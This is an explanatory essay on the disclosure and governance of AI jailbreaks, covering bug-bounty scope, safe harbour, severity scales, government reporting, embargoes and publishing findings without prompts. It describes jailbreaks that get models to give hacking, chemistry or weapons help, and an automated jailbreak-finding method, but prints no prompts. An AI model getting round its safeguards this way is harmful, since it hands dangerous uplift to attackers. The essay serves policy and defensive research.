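| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
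| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

The flaws at the top hurt the company or its customers, while a jailbreak mostly hurts somebody else. Google's explanation for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That accurately describes the software, but a user who gets instructions for a nerve agent in that session could harm other people. Google also said that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible.

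Companies gave other reasons for rejecting reports about AI. Eight said a report had to show real security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results couldn't be reproduced. The last objection has some merit, because a model can refuse a prompt nine times and answer it the tenth. To address it, Longpre and Appel proposed in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) that researchers use a standard form to record the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often the bad output appears.

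Piao and colleagues read the companies' policies but didn't submit any reports, so they can't tell how the companies would have responded. A company may exclude jailbreaks from its bounty and still read the ones people email to it. The policies were also changing fast. The earliest mention of AI Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. In 2024 alone, at least 20 companies changed what they said about AI, and the data stop in August 2025.

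Most companies and most academic researchers focus on technical flaws, while most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved unsafe content. That comparison depends on what gets into an incident database, because journalists and members of the public submit many of the entries and are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a stolen model.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

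To test a safeguard, a researcher usually has to ask for something the developer's usage policy forbids. The developer can then close the researcher's account and could in principle sue. Longpre and Appel add that companies often ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection in terms broad enough to deter honest research.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of the others. Of all 264 companies, some of which had no policy, about a fifth offered a safe harbour.

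Even then, a jailbreaker may not be covered. The promise typically applies to flaws within the programme's scope, and most of the programmes that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Anthropic, for example, extends safe harbour to people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in line with its security policy. In the same policy, it excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to report them by email. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the promise covers someone who does so.

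Longpre and Appel want companies to refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the published testing rules, and their project includes legal wording that developers can adopt. The full paper behind their proposal has 34 authors, including employees of Google and Microsoft, so the idea isn't obviously unacceptable to large developers. However, a developer's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor, or a government that decides a jailbreak is a matter of national security.

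### How a severity score rates publication

Companies and governments also need to agree on how bad a jailbreak is before they can agree on what people may publish about it. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for uplift, breadth, ease of use and discoverability (how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique). They can then raise the result at their discretion but can't lower it.

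Assessors measure uplift against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if no one fixes it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. The draft assumes no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives no uplift and would be rated CJS-0.

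Publishing a jailbreak raises its total score. If a jailbreak scores 2 each for uplift, breadth and ease of use, and 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, its total is 6. Publication gives it the top score for discoverability. If that is 4, as it is for uplift, the total rises to 10.

This is a reasonable measure of danger, because a jailbreak that thousands of people can copy is more dangerous than one in a single researcher's notebook. But using the score for other purposes causes problems. A bounty that paid by total score would pay most for jailbreaks that were already public. A developer could get low scores through NDAs, without doing any engineering. And if a government restricts a model whenever a jailbreak reaches a certain level, a researcher may trigger the restriction by publishing.

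The discoverability rule also needs work. Even an unpublished technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that secrecy would be pointless. A jailbreak that experts find in hours and then report privately could therefore qualify for both the full score and zero. If other people are likely to find the same jailbreak, its score should depend more on how hard it was to find than on whether the first person to report it kept it secret.

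CNAS has proposed a different scale with four factors. Two of them, universality and how dangerous the unlocked material is, resemble Anthropic's. The third is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. The fourth is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. For this factor, CNAS distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt, but Anthropic's draft does not. Under that draft, a researcher who describes an attack in general terms might therefore get the same discoverability score as one who posts the prompt, and would have less reason to be careful.

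Whichever scale people use, the developer usually applies it at present. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about how well their safeguards withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate jailbreaks as less severe. The two want each company to publish its criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. The company's leadership could overrule the expert, but would have to sign off on the decision, and published statistics would include it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. In summer 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

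### What governments ask to be told

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic promised to quickly share newly discovered jailbreaks and patterns of abuse with the US government. According to The Decoder, the company will also give government partners early access to any model that advances capabilities in security-sensitive areas. These commitments don't bind Anthropic's competitors.

Existing laws mostly concern harm. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Both usually require a report only after somebody has been hurt or something important has been damaged, so a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody misuses would generally not have to be reported.

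CNAS wants the US government to hear about jailbreaks much earlier. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. The two agencies would then assess how severe each jailbreak is and respond accordingly, by asking for a simple fix, limiting access to verified users or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. They would also meet the developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

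Such a process would have helped in June 2026. Officials could have run the comparison with other models before issuing the order, but Anthropic ran it only afterwards. But under the proposal the government would also authorise public disclosure, which in practice gives it a veto. The NSA breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own reasons to keep a good attack secret. Anthropic notes that, for software flaws, the US government's stated position is that responsible disclosure is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". CNAS doesn't say whether the same presumption would apply to jailbreaks, which is an important omission.

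### Reaching every company at once

Flaws often carry over from one model to another, so a researcher may have to warn half a dozen companies, each with its own reporting form or none. Longpre and Appel propose a central office, the Disclosure Coordination Center, that would pass each report to everyone who can act on it, including the developer and the firms that host the model or build products on it. After a delay, the office would inform the public.

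According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI in July 2026, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the process CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. CERT/CC has spent decades getting rival vendors to fix shared problems on a common timetable.

CERT/CC can't force anyone to cooperate, however. With software, vendors know that it will publish the flaw when the deadline passes. That threat is weaker if the flaw is a jailbreak for biological weapons, because a developer can be fairly sure CERT/CC won't publish the prompt. CERT/CC could still announce that a company's model has a universal jailbreak that remains unfixed after the deadline. Project Zero already publishes something similar for software, though at the start of the embargo. Customers and regulators would pay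 attention to such a notice, and attackers wouldn't learn much from it.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement can be quicker than any public process, but it covers only the forum's members. Once a jailbreak no longer works on a company's own models, the company has little reason to tell competitors whose models are still vulnerable, except the hope that they will share in return. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies and the relevant governments at the same time.

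### Publishing everything

Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous hacker known for jailbreaking every leading model, comes closest to the view that people should publish whatever they find. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes Pliny's group, BT6, as 28 well-meaning hackers "obsessed with radical transparency". Pliny also turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's jailbreak challenge.

Full publication has much in its favor. It needs nobody's permission, and no company can suppress a prompt that is already public. Every affected developer learns of the attack on the same day, which no private channel manages yet. People who reported attacks privately sometimes got an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI. Full publication also lets outsiders check the claim. In June 2026 Pliny posted screenshots that appeared to show Fable 5 giving useful information about hacking, chemistry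 and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Readers couldn't settle this from screenshots, but they could have tried the method themselves if Pliny had published all of it.

The main problem with publishing a jailbreak is that anyone can use it, and every affected model is still vulnerable on the day of publication. The people who gain most are those who couldn't have found the jailbreak themselves. People who published software flaws could argue that publicity made vendors fix them faster, but there is little evidence that it has this effect for jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gives access to information about weapons that could kill thousands, one successful misuse could outweigh the benefits of many publications.

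### Publishing after a deadline

Longpre and Appel's proposed office would set a period of silence for each sensitive flaw and consider requests to extend it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise want an embargo that ends when the developer has fixed the jailbreak or had reasonable time to do so. A deadline hurries the developer. It also lets researchers know when they will get public credit, which an NDA doesn't.

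Experience with software supports deadlines, since vendors meet Project Zero's deadline for nearly all the flaws it reports. But a universal jailbreak often affects several companies, which must all meet the same deadline. Suppose five companies are affected and each has an 80% chance of meeting it, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. About two times out of three, the researcher would publish an attack that still works on at least one company's model. Extending the deadline to suit the slowest company would take pressure off the company that most needs it.

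It also isn't clear what a developer should have done by the deadline. Developers can block a particular prompt in days, but a new method for producing jailbreaks is harder to block. The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem with its automated method for finding jailbreaks. It published in February 2026, after giving developers at least six weeks' notice, close to CERT/CC's default of 45 days.

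Six weeks was probably long enough for developers to prepare for the method but not to solve the problem, since the institute quickly broke GPT-5.5 two months later. But a longer delay would probably have achieved little if nobody knew how to build a complete fix. Customers and officials could easily have taken Anthropic's January bounty results to mean that safeguards like its newest classifiers were close to solid. A public result from a government institute corrected that impression, which a private warning to the developers wouldn't have done. The decision to publish looks right on those grounds, though it would have been much harder to justify if the paper had included ready-made prompts for biological weapons.

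### Telling only developers and governments

A private report reaches the people who can install a fix and puts nobody at extra risk. If a jailbreak unlocks something catastrophic, it seems sensible to tell only the company and perhaps the government. The biological bounties are stricter, because it isn't clear that participants may tell even the government without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the bounties' NDAs to include an exception for telling the government.

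Outsiders then have to trust both parties. Without a publication date, they can't tell whether a company fixed a jailbreak in a week, fixed it badly or ignored it. Telling the government also doesn't guarantee a calm response. Amazon's researchers published nothing about Fable 5, but the episode still ended in a shutdown, and almost nobody outside could read the paper to judge whether the jailbreak justified it.

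That episode seems to have changed what people publish, even though no one wrote a rule about it. In July 2026, a month after posting the claims about Fable 5, Pliny held back a jailbreak and cited the political climate. Anyone who posted a more serious jailbreak than Amazon's had to consider that the government might react the same way again.

Withholding a jailbreak for fear of an overreaction protects people only if the developer finds out about it some other way. A hacker with a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 could give it to Anthropic without signing anything. For most other models, the hacker would have to sign an NDA, send the jailbreak to an email address or keep it private. If this fear stops researchers from publishing and they don't report their findings either, governments will know less than before about how well safeguards work.

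### Publishing findings without working prompts

Maple and colleagues already follow a compromise: they describe the attack in general terms and withhold the prompts and the dangerous answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend doing the same once an embargo ends. Customers and governments then learn that a safeguard failed, and other developers learn where to look, but an attacker with little skill gets no prompt to paste into a chat window.

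AI agents that rebuild attacks from papers have weakened this protection. Researchers who respond by publishing less detail end up in the same position as Pliny with the screenshots. They can exaggerate a jailbreak, and a company can deny that it was real while refusing to discuss the details.

An independent body could check the evidence in private and publish only the verdict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give this job to their clearinghouse, which would have outside specialists examine the model's answers and would grade every company's jailbreaks on the same scale. Developers would fund the bounties but wouldn't do the grading. The clearinghouse would have to store working jailbreaks for several companies' models, including some that nobody had fixed yet, and a well-funded attacker might find it easier to steal them than to find new ones.
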